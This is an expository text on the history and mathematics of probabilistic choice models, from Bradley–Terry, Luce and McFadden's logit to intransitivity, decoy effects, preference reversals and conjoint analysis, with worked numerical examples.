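Thurstone stated his law for choices between two options. Shoppers and commuters usually have more than two, and between 1952 and 1974 statisticians, psychologists and economists developed a formula for choices among any number of options. The formula is easy to calculate with, but it depends on a strong assumption about how adding an option affects people's choices.

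The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-item version of the logit model in 1952. They gave each item a positive number v and assumed that item i beats item j with probability v_i/(v_i + v_j). The odds of i over j are then v_i/v_j, and the log-odds equal the difference between the two items' scores, where a score is the logarithm of v. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, each pair has odds of 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. Thurstone's Case V gives 91 per cent for the same example.

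### Luce's axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that removing options from a choice set, the list from which a respondent picks, leaves the relative chances of choosing the others unchanged. Suppose a café's customers choose coffee 60 per cent of the time, tea 30 per cent and milk 10 per cent. If the café runs out of milk, then under Luce's choice axiom they would choose coffee 60/90, or 67 per cent, of the time and tea 33 per cent.

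Luce proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when every option has a positive number v such that

P(i from S) = v_i / Σ v_j

where S is the choice set and the sum runs over everything in it. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The choices fix the values of v except for a common multiplier, as Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains. The café's values could be 6, 3 and 1, or 60, 30 and 10. Coffee has twice the v of tea in both versions, but this means only that the odds are 2 to 1, not that customers like coffee twice as much.

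Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

P(i from S) / P(j from S) = (v_i / Σ v_k) / (v_j / Σ v_k)

= v_i / v_j

The sum cancels, so the odds of choosing i over j don't depend on which other options are in S. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It is convenient because a researcher can estimate the relative preference for coffee over tea from any list that includes both.

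### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in a 1960 review of Luce's book that IIA can give absurd results. His example used recordings of classical music, but later writers usually use buses.

A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. The car, the red bus and the blue bus must all have the same v, so Luce's formula gives each of them one third. But the commuter will presumably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car over the red bus should therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. With ten identical buses in different colours, the formula would reduce the car's share to one eleventh.

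Duplicates can change which kind of transport appears more popular. If the commuter drives 60 per cent of the time when there is one bus, v is 3 for the car and 2 for the bus. With two buses, the car's share falls to 3/7, or 43 per cent, and most trips are by bus.

Case V has the same problem if a researcher extends it to three options with independent impressions. Three options with equal scale values and equal dispersions are interchangeable, so each is chosen one third of the time. The car keeps its one-half share only if the impressions of the two buses rise and fall together. In Thurstone's terms, the correlation r must be close to 1 for the two buses and lower for the pairs that include the car. If r were the same for every pair, each option would still be chosen one third of the time.

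### From random utility to the logit formula

Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, derived Luce's formula from the idea that people choose whatever benefits them most. He first circulated the derivation in a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and published it in 1974.

McFadden wrote the utility of option i as U_i = V_i + ε_i. V_i depends on things the researcher has measured, such as fare and journey time, and ε_i covers everything else. He assumed the ε terms are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, also called the double exponential or Gumbel distribution. The probability that such a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and the density is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

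Suppose that ε_i happens to equal x. Option i then beats option j if ε_j is less than x + V_i − V_j, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(V_j − V_i)). Because the draws are independent, the probability that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of ε_i at x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), and integrating over every possible x gives

P(i) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−A e^(−x)) dx, where A = Σ e^(V_j − V_i)

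The sum in A includes i itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into that of e^(−At) from zero to infinity, which is 1/A. Therefore

P(i) = e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j)

This is Luce's formula with v equal to e^V. Economists call it the conditional or multinomial logit model. Multinomial logit models already existed, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes McFadden's derivation from an economic theory of choice as entirely new. The formula assumes a fixed spread for the noise. Choices alone can't separate that spread from the size of V, a limitation that later caused problems in conjoint analysis.

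McFadden also made V a weighted sum of an option's attributes, so a researcher who has estimated the weights for cost, walking and waiting can calculate V for a railway that doesn't exist yet and add the railway to the list of options. Thurstone could give a scale value only to items his respondents had compared.

Programs also use the logit formula to turn a language model's scores into probabilities for the next token, with the sampling temperature corresponding to the spread of the noise. In chatbot training, human annotators or AI judges pick the better of two responses, and common methods assume that these picks follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) used McFadden's formula to extend one such method to picks from longer lists. These uses don't establish that a trained model's own choices between jobs or outcomes satisfy IIA, because adding an option to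 the prompt can also change the model's scores for the existing options.

### When Thurstone's and Luce's models coincide

Luce had noticed that his predictions for pairs were almost identical to those of Case V, and asked which distribution of impressions would make the two theories agree exactly. Earlier researchers had found part of the answer. For pairs, a Thurstone model with independent impressions is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two impressions has a logistic distribution. Extreme-value noise produces that distribution and also makes the two theories agree for lists of any length.

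Yellott settled whether any other noise would do the same in models where the impressions are independent and have the same distribution apart from their position on the scale. He found other distributions that match Luce's axiom when respondents choose only from pairs. When they also choose from sets of three, only extreme-value noise matches it. Case V therefore never coincides exactly with Luce's model. Yellott also conjectured that choices from sets of three would always identify the noise in such models, but a counterexample in his later note disproved this. The counterexample doesn't affect his result about Luce's axiom.

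Luce's model and Thurstone's Case V differ little in practice. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each 75 per cent of the time, and respondents then choose from all three. Luce's formula gives shares of 69, 23 and 8 per cent, while Case V gives about 71, 23 and 5 per cent. A researcher would need many hundreds of answers to tell which is right, so the choice between normal and extreme-value noise usually matters less than the assumption that the noise is independent. Yellott showed that choices can't identify the distribution of the impressions if those impressions may be correlated.

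If a choice among one coffee, one tea and one milk is replaced with a choice among ten identical cups of each, the chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Yellott also found that, among the models he considered, only the one with extreme-value noise guarantees this for any number of cups. With normal noise, the drink with the highest scale value would be chosen more often, because the best of ten impressions varies less than a single impression. Luce's model thus handles duplicates correctly when every option has the same number of them, but it fails in the bus example because only the bus has a duplicate.

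### Noise within a person and differences between people

Thurstone and McFadden used nearly the same mathematics to make different claims about the respondent. Thurstone attributed the noise to fluctuation within a person, who may answer the same question differently tomorrow. McFadden, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, treated each person's choice as determined. Choices are random only from the point of view of the researcher, who picks people at random and doesn't know everything that affects their choices.

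Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's model into economics around 1960. In 1977 the econometrician Charles Manski listed what the random term might contain, including unmeasured attributes of the options, unmeasured differences in taste and errors in the data. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalled reasoning that people with different tastes would make different choices in their own interest, and that costs would determine the point at which people switch from one option to another.

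Suppose that 70 per cent of the commuters on a street drive and 30 per cent take the bus. The split could reflect stable differences between commuters or variation in each commuter's own choices. Only recording the same people's choices a second time would show which.

The source of the noise affects how to interpret a choice of the option with the lower V. If the bus has the lower V and the noise is fluctuation, a commuter who takes the bus has picked the option that is usually worse for them. If the noise is information missing from the data, the bus may be better for that commuter every day, perhaps because parking is difficult at their office. V then describes an average over people who look alike in the data, and may not match any one person's utility.

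Independence is also hard to defend when the noise represents unmeasured tastes, because a commuter who dislikes buses for reasons missing from the data will probably dislike both the red bus and the blue bus.

### What nested logit, probit and mixed logit relax

Economists responded to the bus problem with models in which similar options can share some of their noise.

Nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden introduced in the 1970s, sorts the options into groups. It can be pictured as a commuter choosing first between car and bus, then between buses. The model gives each group a combined utility of λ ln Σ e^(V_j/λ), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the options in the group become closer substitutes. If the car and both buses have a V of 0, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is one third at λ = 1, where the model reduces to ordinary logit, and 41 per cent at λ = 0.5, and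 it approaches one half as λ approaches 0. IIA still holds between two options in the same group. The researcher must also choose the groups, which is easy with buses but harder with policies or moral outcomes.

Probit uses normal noise, as Thurstone did, and lets the researcher estimate correlations that differ from pair to pair. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a version of probit that allows both correlated noise and tastes that vary between people. If the noise for the two buses has a correlation of 0.8 and the noise for the car is independent, the car keeps about 43 per cent of the trips. Probit is harder to compute because the probabilities have no simple formula, and with more than a few options researchers had to estimate them by simulation. As in Thurstone's model,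 several sets of correlations can fit the same choices.

Mixed logit keeps McFadden's formula for each person or subgroup but lets the weights in V differ between them. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to the red bus with odds of 9 to 1, and the other half prefer the bus with the same odds. The car gets half of all trips. Adding the blue bus cuts the car's share to 9/11 in the first half and 1/19 in the second, an average of 44 per cent. The population violates IIA even though each half satisfies it exactly, so a violation in pooled data can come entirely from differences between people.

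McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model arbitrarily closely. This flexibility makes it useful for forecasting, but it also means that a good fit reveals little about how people choose. All three models still assume that adding an option doesn't change the utilities of the existing ones, so a new option can make people choose an existing one less often but never more often. In later experiments, adding a decoy made people choose an existing option more often, which violated this rule too.

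### How the Hausman–McFadden test checks IIA

Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test of IIA in 1984. A researcher fits the logit model to everyone's choices, then removes one option along with everyone who chose it and fits the model again. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same weights, so the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

For example, suppose the weight on a minute of walking is −0.069 in the full data, with a standard error of 0.006, and −0.075 after removing the blue bus, with a standard error of 0.010. The two fits share data, so the variance of the difference is the second variance minus the first. Its standard error is √(0.010² − 0.006²), or 0.008, so a difference of 0.006 could easily arise by chance. If the second estimate were −0.120 instead, the difference would be more than six standard errors, which would be strong evidence against the model. The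 full test compares all the weights at once.

The test can reject IIA because the similar options share noise, because the researcher left out an attribute, or because the researcher misjudged how tastes vary, and it doesn't show which. It can also miss a real violation if the sample is small or if the violation would have shown up only when a different option was removed. The test compares two fits to the same data, so it needs no new choices. An experimenter who can ask respondents again with an option removed can check IIA more directly, which is easy with a language model.

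### The forecast for San Francisco's BART railway

McFadden wanted to test his method by forecasting the use of a form of transport new to the area, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was then under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually forecast travel with gravity models, in which the number of trips between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden's team instead modelled how individuals chose to get to work. They surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when BART was running.

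The official forecast in 1973 had BART carrying about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden, who also gave these figures in his Nobel lecture, attributed the official forecast to loose gravity calculations and some boosterism. The test was unusually demanding because it compared the forecast with what people did. The team had also fitted its model to real journeys, whereas Thurstone had only his students' answers.

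McFadden admitted that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", since they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) shows how much this could matter. Train, who also worked at Berkeley, fitted a logit model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened and compared its predictions with a sample taken afterwards. The table gives the predicted and observed figures as percentages of work trips.

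| Way of getting to work | McFadden, predicted | McFadden, actual | Train, predicted | Train, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 6.8 |

Train's model predicted nearly twice as many BART trips as people made. All of the excess came from people it predicted would walk to a station, who made up 7.5 per cent of workers in the forecast but only 0.6 per cent, or four people, in reality. It predicted somewhat too few people reaching BART by bus or by car. McFadden's table combines everyone who used BART, so errors about how they reached the station could cancel out. Train also mentioned that it was difficult to get reasonable forecasts from these models. The close match at 6.3 per cent is evidence for the method, but a similar model from the same research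 was far off.

Train examined whether IIA was to blame. He had relied on it to add three new options, BART reached on foot, by bus or by car. If commuters regard the various kinds of public transport as close substitutes, a logit model will predict too much total use of them, as it does with the two buses. The model overpredicted public transport use by 37 per cent. Train then tried two models in which commuters first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then choose a particular kind of public transport. One of them, a form of nested logit, still overpredicted by 22 per cent, and the other by 35 per cent. He concluded that the failure of IIA might have contributed but wasn't the main cause.

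A second possibility was that walking to BART had drawbacks that no earlier form of transport shared, so data from before BART opened couldn't reveal them. Train fitted a new model to the later sample and found that people chose to walk to BART significantly less often than the option's measured attributes implied. When he removed that option and predicted the rest, the predictions were much closer to what people did, though they still had too many bus trips and too little driving alone.

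The remaining error probably came from the data. To estimate walking times for 1975, analysts started with a computer simulation of the bus network planned for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining ones. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data, although the bus system had hardly changed. In Train's model, adding ten minutes of walking to a round trip halves the odds of choosing the bus over driving, so walking times that were too short would have made the bus look considerably more attractive than it was.

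## Experiments in which people's choices broke the axioms, from 1969

The models of Thurstone, Luce and McFadden all rule out certain patterns of choice. Starting in 1969, psychologists designed options to produce such patterns, and some economists tried to eliminate the patterns.

### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

Someone with transitive preferences who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Because people don't always answer the same way, researchers need a version of this rule for probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half. Stochastic transitivity then has three forms:

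- Weak: P(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate: P(A,C) ≥ the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C)
- Strong: P(A,C) ≥ the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C)

Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, treat such principles as bounds on rational choice, from perfect consistency, the strictest, to weak stochastic transitivity, the loosest. Choices violate weak stochastic transitivity when they form a cycle, in which most answers favour A over B, most favour B over C, and most favour C over A.

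Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both imply the strong form. In each, the probability of choosing A over C depends only on the gap between their scale values. That gap is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as large as either.

Case III, which gives each option its own dispersion, implies only the moderate and weak forms. Suppose A, B and C have scale values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and dispersions of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A and B are 0.5 apart and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.14, so A beats B more than 99.9 per cent of the time. C varies so much that B beats it only 57 per cent of the time and A only 63 per cent. The strong form fails because it requires A to beat C more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The moderate form holds because it requires only 57 per cent, and there is no cycle.

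The respondent in this example has a definite order, A then B then C. A researcher who fitted Case V would see a large misfit and might wrongly conclude that the respondent has no order. A violation of the strong form can therefore be a reason to use a model with unequal dispersions, but no choice of dispersions in Case III can produce a cycle.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles of preference rather than measure how common they are. He used five gambles, each paying either a prize or nothing.

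| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference between a and e is easy to see, so the same people might take e for its better chance of winning. They would be following a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder, in which people decide by the more important attribute if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise by the other attribute.

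Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but preferred gamble e to gamble a. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

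Six of the eight students had cycles in their choice shares, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind but, when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

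The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the task, 13 met his criterion for a potential cycle with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning. He doubted that the behaviour was irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice. He had built these gambles to exploit that habit.

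### Cycles without cyclical preferences

A cycle in the choice shares doesn't prove that anyone had a cyclical preference, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). In their example, a lecturer teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest place for a meeting. She ranks the places A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday. Over the three days, she therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, though her ranking is transitive every day.

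Regenwetter and colleagues proposed testing whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of rankings, with one ranking drawn afresh for each choice. This is a random utility model with no assumption about the shape of the noise. It allows some cycles, but the shares must satisfy

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so no ranking contributes more than 1 to the left-hand side. The lecturer's shares give exactly 1. A cycle with shares of 70 per cent gives 1.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. The test can also reject answers that contain no cycle. For example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time to pass.

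The student with the most striking results in Tversky's experiment had a sum of 1.15 for gambles a, d and e. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error is about 0.16, so the excess over 1 could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of Tversky's eight students violated them significantly. They also cited a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who corrected the distribution used in Tversky's test and found one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity instead of five.

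They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Only 2 of the 54 sets of answers violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

However, Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, showed that a mixture of rankings can also fit a respondent who is never transitive. For example, a respondent might answer all three pairs in each of 100 rounds, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A in 66 rounds and making the opposite choices in the other 34. The shares are almost the same as the lecturer's and pass the test, although every round contains a cycle. Distinguishing this respondent from one who follows a transitive ranking in every round requires keeping the choices from each round, not just the share for each pair.

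Birnbaum also disputed the assumption that each answer is an independent draw. For 15 of the 18 students in the replication, answers were more alike in rounds closer together, as if their preferences had drifted during the experiment. He still thought there was very little evidence for Tversky's cycles. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) had used a model that gives each person a true order plus random slips, and estimated that about 1 per cent of participants were truly intransitive in one set of three choices.

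The dispute has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time to reanalyse Tversky's data and four replications. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model fitted well and predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity. With 20 choices per pair, several models can fit the data, so the conclusion depends heavily on which ones a researcher compares. Intransitive cycles seem uncommon in unselected people, but the evidence doesn't rule them out for a minority.

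### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 Tversky published a theory of choice called elimination by aspects, which doesn't require people to work out a total value for each option. An aspect is a feature that an option has or lacks, such as a price below £100, and each aspect has a weight. The person chooses in steps:

1. Ignore the aspects that all the remaining options share, and draw one of the others at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
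2. Eliminate every option that lacks this aspect.
3. Repeat until one option is left.

Unlike Luce's formula, the theory predicts the right shares for the car and the red and blue buses. Suppose the car offers privacy and both buses spare the commuter from having to park. These two aspects have equal weight, and each bus's colour has a tiny weight. Half the time the commuter draws privacy and takes the car. The other half they draw "no parking", which eliminates the car, and the colours then decide between the buses. The car keeps half the trips and each bus gets a quarter.

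Choices between similar options also break the strong form of stochastic transitivity under this theory. If the red bus offers a free newspaper, with a weight of 0.01, the commuter will always choose it over the same bus without one, because the newspaper is the only aspect that differs. The commuter chooses the bus without a newspaper over the car half the time. The strong form then implies that the commuter will always choose the bus with the newspaper over the car, but the theory predicts 50.2 per cent. The theory's prediction seems right, since few people would switch from a car to a bus for a free newspaper.

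According to elimination by aspects, a new option takes its share mainly from the options it resembles. Marketing researchers called this the similarity hypothesis, and they soon found new options that mainly reduced the share of options they did not resemble.

### Decoys and regularity

Suppose hotel A costs £80 a night and has a rating of 6, while hotel B costs £120 and has a rating of 8. A traveller might reasonably prefer either. Now add hotel D, which costs £130 and has a rating of 7. D costs more than B and has a lower rating, but its rating is higher than A's. D is a decoy, B is its target and A is the competitor.

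Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that people can become more likely to choose one of two options, the target, when a decoy is added that is worse than the target but not worse than the other option. People chose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, either from two options or from those two plus a decoy. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, the decoy moved choices towards the target in every category except lottery tickets.

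This breaks a condition called regularity, which holds that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Every random utility model implies regularity. In these models each option has some utility at the moment of choice, so a traveller who picks B from all three hotels must value B more than A and more than D. The same traveller would have picked B if D had not been on the list. Adding D therefore cannot make B more likely to be chosen.

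The argument holds whatever the shape of the noise or its correlations. Differences between people can explain a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not a failure of regularity, because if each person satisfies regularity, so does the average. The only assumption a researcher can give up is that an option's utility has the same distribution whatever else is on the list.

| Model | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Regularity |
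|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case V, Bradley–Terry and Luce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case III | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any mixture of rankings | No | No | No | Yes |

In 1989, Itamar Simonson described a related pattern, the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when it is in the middle of the range. In an experiment he ran with Tversky, one group chose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera and split evenly. Another group could also choose a $470 camera, and 22 per cent of them chose the cheapest camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive.

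Among those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72 per cent now took the $240 one, compared with 50 per cent before. This is good evidence against the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The evidence against regularity is weak, because the $240 camera's share of all choices rose by only 7 points, about one standard error with roughly 110 people in each group. A random utility model could accommodate the result if the expensive camera mostly attracted people who would otherwise have bought the cheapest. Decoys are therefore a more serious problem for such models than this result is.

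It is less certain how often decoys work outside the laboratory. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appears when numbers describe every attribute, as in the hotel example. It typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph. People can see that the decoy is worse than the target more easily from numbers than from a photograph. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published a similar series of attempts to produce the effect, most of which failed.

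Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the target beats the decoy and don't already strongly prefer one of the two original options. Simonson likewise objected that the failed studies had removed what makes the effect work. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that a decoy won't shift most purchases. Choices on paper between options with a few stated attributes are close to the conditions in which a decoy works, as are most written prompts for language models.

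### Preference reversals between choosing and pricing

Whereas tests of regularity change the list of options, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic changed the question in experiments published in 1971. Participants first chose between bets in pairs, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the first bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

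Many participants chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random errors can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

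In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit psychologists' work on preference reversals as it applied to economics. They listed more than a dozen ways in which the result might be an artefact, including weak incentives, confusion, a habit of asking high prices when selling, and the experimenters being psychologists. Their own experiments controlled for many of these, and they reported that the effect survived. When participants chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the other bet about 56 per cent of the time if the bets were hypothetical, and about 70 per cent of the time if real money depended on their answers.

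A reversal looks like a cycle, in which someone prefers the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to a sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. Only about a tenth of the reversals were such cycles. In most of the others, people had priced the riskier bet above a sum they would choose over it. A likely reason is that a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. Choices might then fit one consistent scale and prices another.

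### Constructed preferences and experience

Slovic and others concluded that people often have no settled preference to report and construct one when asked. They use whatever the question makes prominent, so a different question produces a different preference. On this view, a scale value reflects both the respondent and the method of asking. The claim is strongest for unfamiliar options with difficult trade-offs, such as the gambles, and few people apply it to simple preferences such as $10 over $5.

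Plott, by contrast, suggested in the 1990s that people discover stable preferences through practice, feedback and real consequences, and that their early answers are poor because they lack experience. There is good evidence that experience matters. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against participants who showed reversals, buying and selling bets at the participants' own prices until the participants had lost money. The reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. John List later found that ordinary visitors to a sports card market were reluctant to swap an item he had just given them for another of similar value, while experienced traders swapped readily.

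Such results don't settle where the final preference came from. A participant who has lost money learns to make choices and prices agree, but could do that by changing either one. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in 2003 that people's answers can be orderly even when they depend on an arbitrary number. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered far more than students with low ones, yet nearly all of them offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a better wine than for a lesser one.

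## Conjoint analysis and designed choice experiments, from 1971

Thurstone gave each nationality or handwriting specimen a single scale value, which doesn't show what people liked about it. A company deciding whether to make a phone lighter or cheaper needs to know how much each feature matters to buyers. Conjoint analysis estimates this by describing options as combinations of attributes and recording how people's answers change as the combinations vary.

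Conjoint analysis takes its name from conjoint measurement, a theory that Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. They proved that if people's ranking of combinations of two attributes meets certain conditions, a researcher can assign numbers to the levels of each attribute so that the sums reproduce the ranking. According to a short history by Sawtooth Software, a company that sells programs for conjoint analysis, the marketing professor Paul Green noticed the theory just before 1970 and thought it might explain how buyers make complex purchases. He and Vithala Rao brought it to marketing research in a 1971 paper. More than 130 publications had cited the paper by the time Green (1986) looked back on it in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

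In early conjoint studies, respondents sorted a deck of cards that each described one product. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth proposed a method closer to shopping, where people rarely rank everything on sale. In this type of study, respondents choose one option from each of several sets, and researchers usually analyse the choices with McFadden's logit model (Haaijer and Wedel, *Conjoint Choice Experiments*). The survey is called a discrete choice experiment if a statistical design determines how the options' attributes vary. A typical choice task has four options with eight attributes, according to Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008).

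### Part-worths and willingness to pay

Suppose a dental practice wants to know what patients value in a check-up. It varies the wait (one week or three), the dentist (the patient's usual one or a new one) and the price, and asks patients to choose between two appointments at a time.

| Task | Appointment A | Appointment B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week, new dentist, £60 | 3 weeks, new dentist, £40 | 45% |
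| 2 | 3 weeks, usual dentist, £60 | 3 weeks, new dentist, £40 | 38% |
| 3 | 1 week, usual dentist, £60 | 3 weeks, new dentist, £40 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 week, new dentist, £50 | 3 weeks, usual dentist, £50 | Held back |

The contribution of one level of an attribute to an option's utility is its part-worth. Let w be the part-worth of waiting one week instead of three, d that of seeing the usual dentist instead of a new one, and p the utility lost for each pound of the price. In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference in utility between A and B, so the first three tasks give

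w − 20p = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20

d − 20p = ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.49

w + d − 20p = ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives d = 0.48, and subtracting the second from the third gives w = 0.77. Then 20p = 0.97, so p = 0.0485. A real survey has more tasks than unknowns, so a program finds the part-worths that make the full set of choices most probable.

A patient is indifferent between the shorter wait and saving m pounds when w = pm, so the shorter wait is worth w/p = 0.77/0.0485, or about £16. The usual dentist is worth about £10. Because the coefficient on price is −p, textbooks define willingness to pay as the negative of an attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient.

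This ratio is meaningful even though the unit of utility is arbitrary. If patients answered with half as much noise, the shares would move away from one half and the fitted values of w, d and p would all double. The shorter wait would still be worth £16, because the factor of two cancels.

The ratio is unstable when the price coefficient is small. If patients barely looked at the price and p came out at 0.01, the same value of w would imply that the shorter wait was worth £77. Economists working on contingent valuation fought over a separate question, whether people would really pay what their answers imply.

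### Designing the choice tasks

In the first three tasks, appointment A always costs £20 more than B, so the data can't separate a dislike of high prices from a habit of choosing B. Suppose patients tend to pick the first appointment listed, which adds 0.2 to the log-odds of A. The 0.97 we calculated is then 20p minus 0.2, so the true value of 20p is 1.17 and the shorter wait is worth only £13. Swapping A and B for half the patients would remove the error.

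The practice could describe eight appointments using two levels of each attribute, and pair them in 28 ways. Most surveys have far more combinations than anyone could ask about, so researchers select a subset. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) recommends that the subset generally allow for interactions between attributes. For example, seeing the usual dentist may matter less to patients who can get an appointment quickly. The sums above assume that it matters equally whether the wait is short or long.

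Some tasks are also more informative than others, since near-unanimous choices are poor evidence of how far apart the options are. Choosing the most informative tasks therefore requires some knowledge of the part-worths the survey is meant to estimate. Johnston and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg" problem and suggest using earlier studies and pilots to get initial values. They also cite evidence that respondents choose less consistently as designs become more statistically efficient and more complex, so a more efficient design can produce worse data in practice.

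### The error-scale problem

Now suppose the practice repeats the survey in another town and gets values of 0.385, 0.24 and 0.02425 for w, d and p, each half of the original. Patients there may care half as much about everything, or they may have the same tastes but answer with twice as much noise. Researchers can't tell which from the logit model, because doubling all tastes has the same effect on choices as halving the noise. The size of the noise is called the error scale. The shorter wait is worth £16 in both towns, so a researcher who saw w fall from 0.77 to 0.385 and concluded that patients in the second town mind waiting less could easily be wrong.

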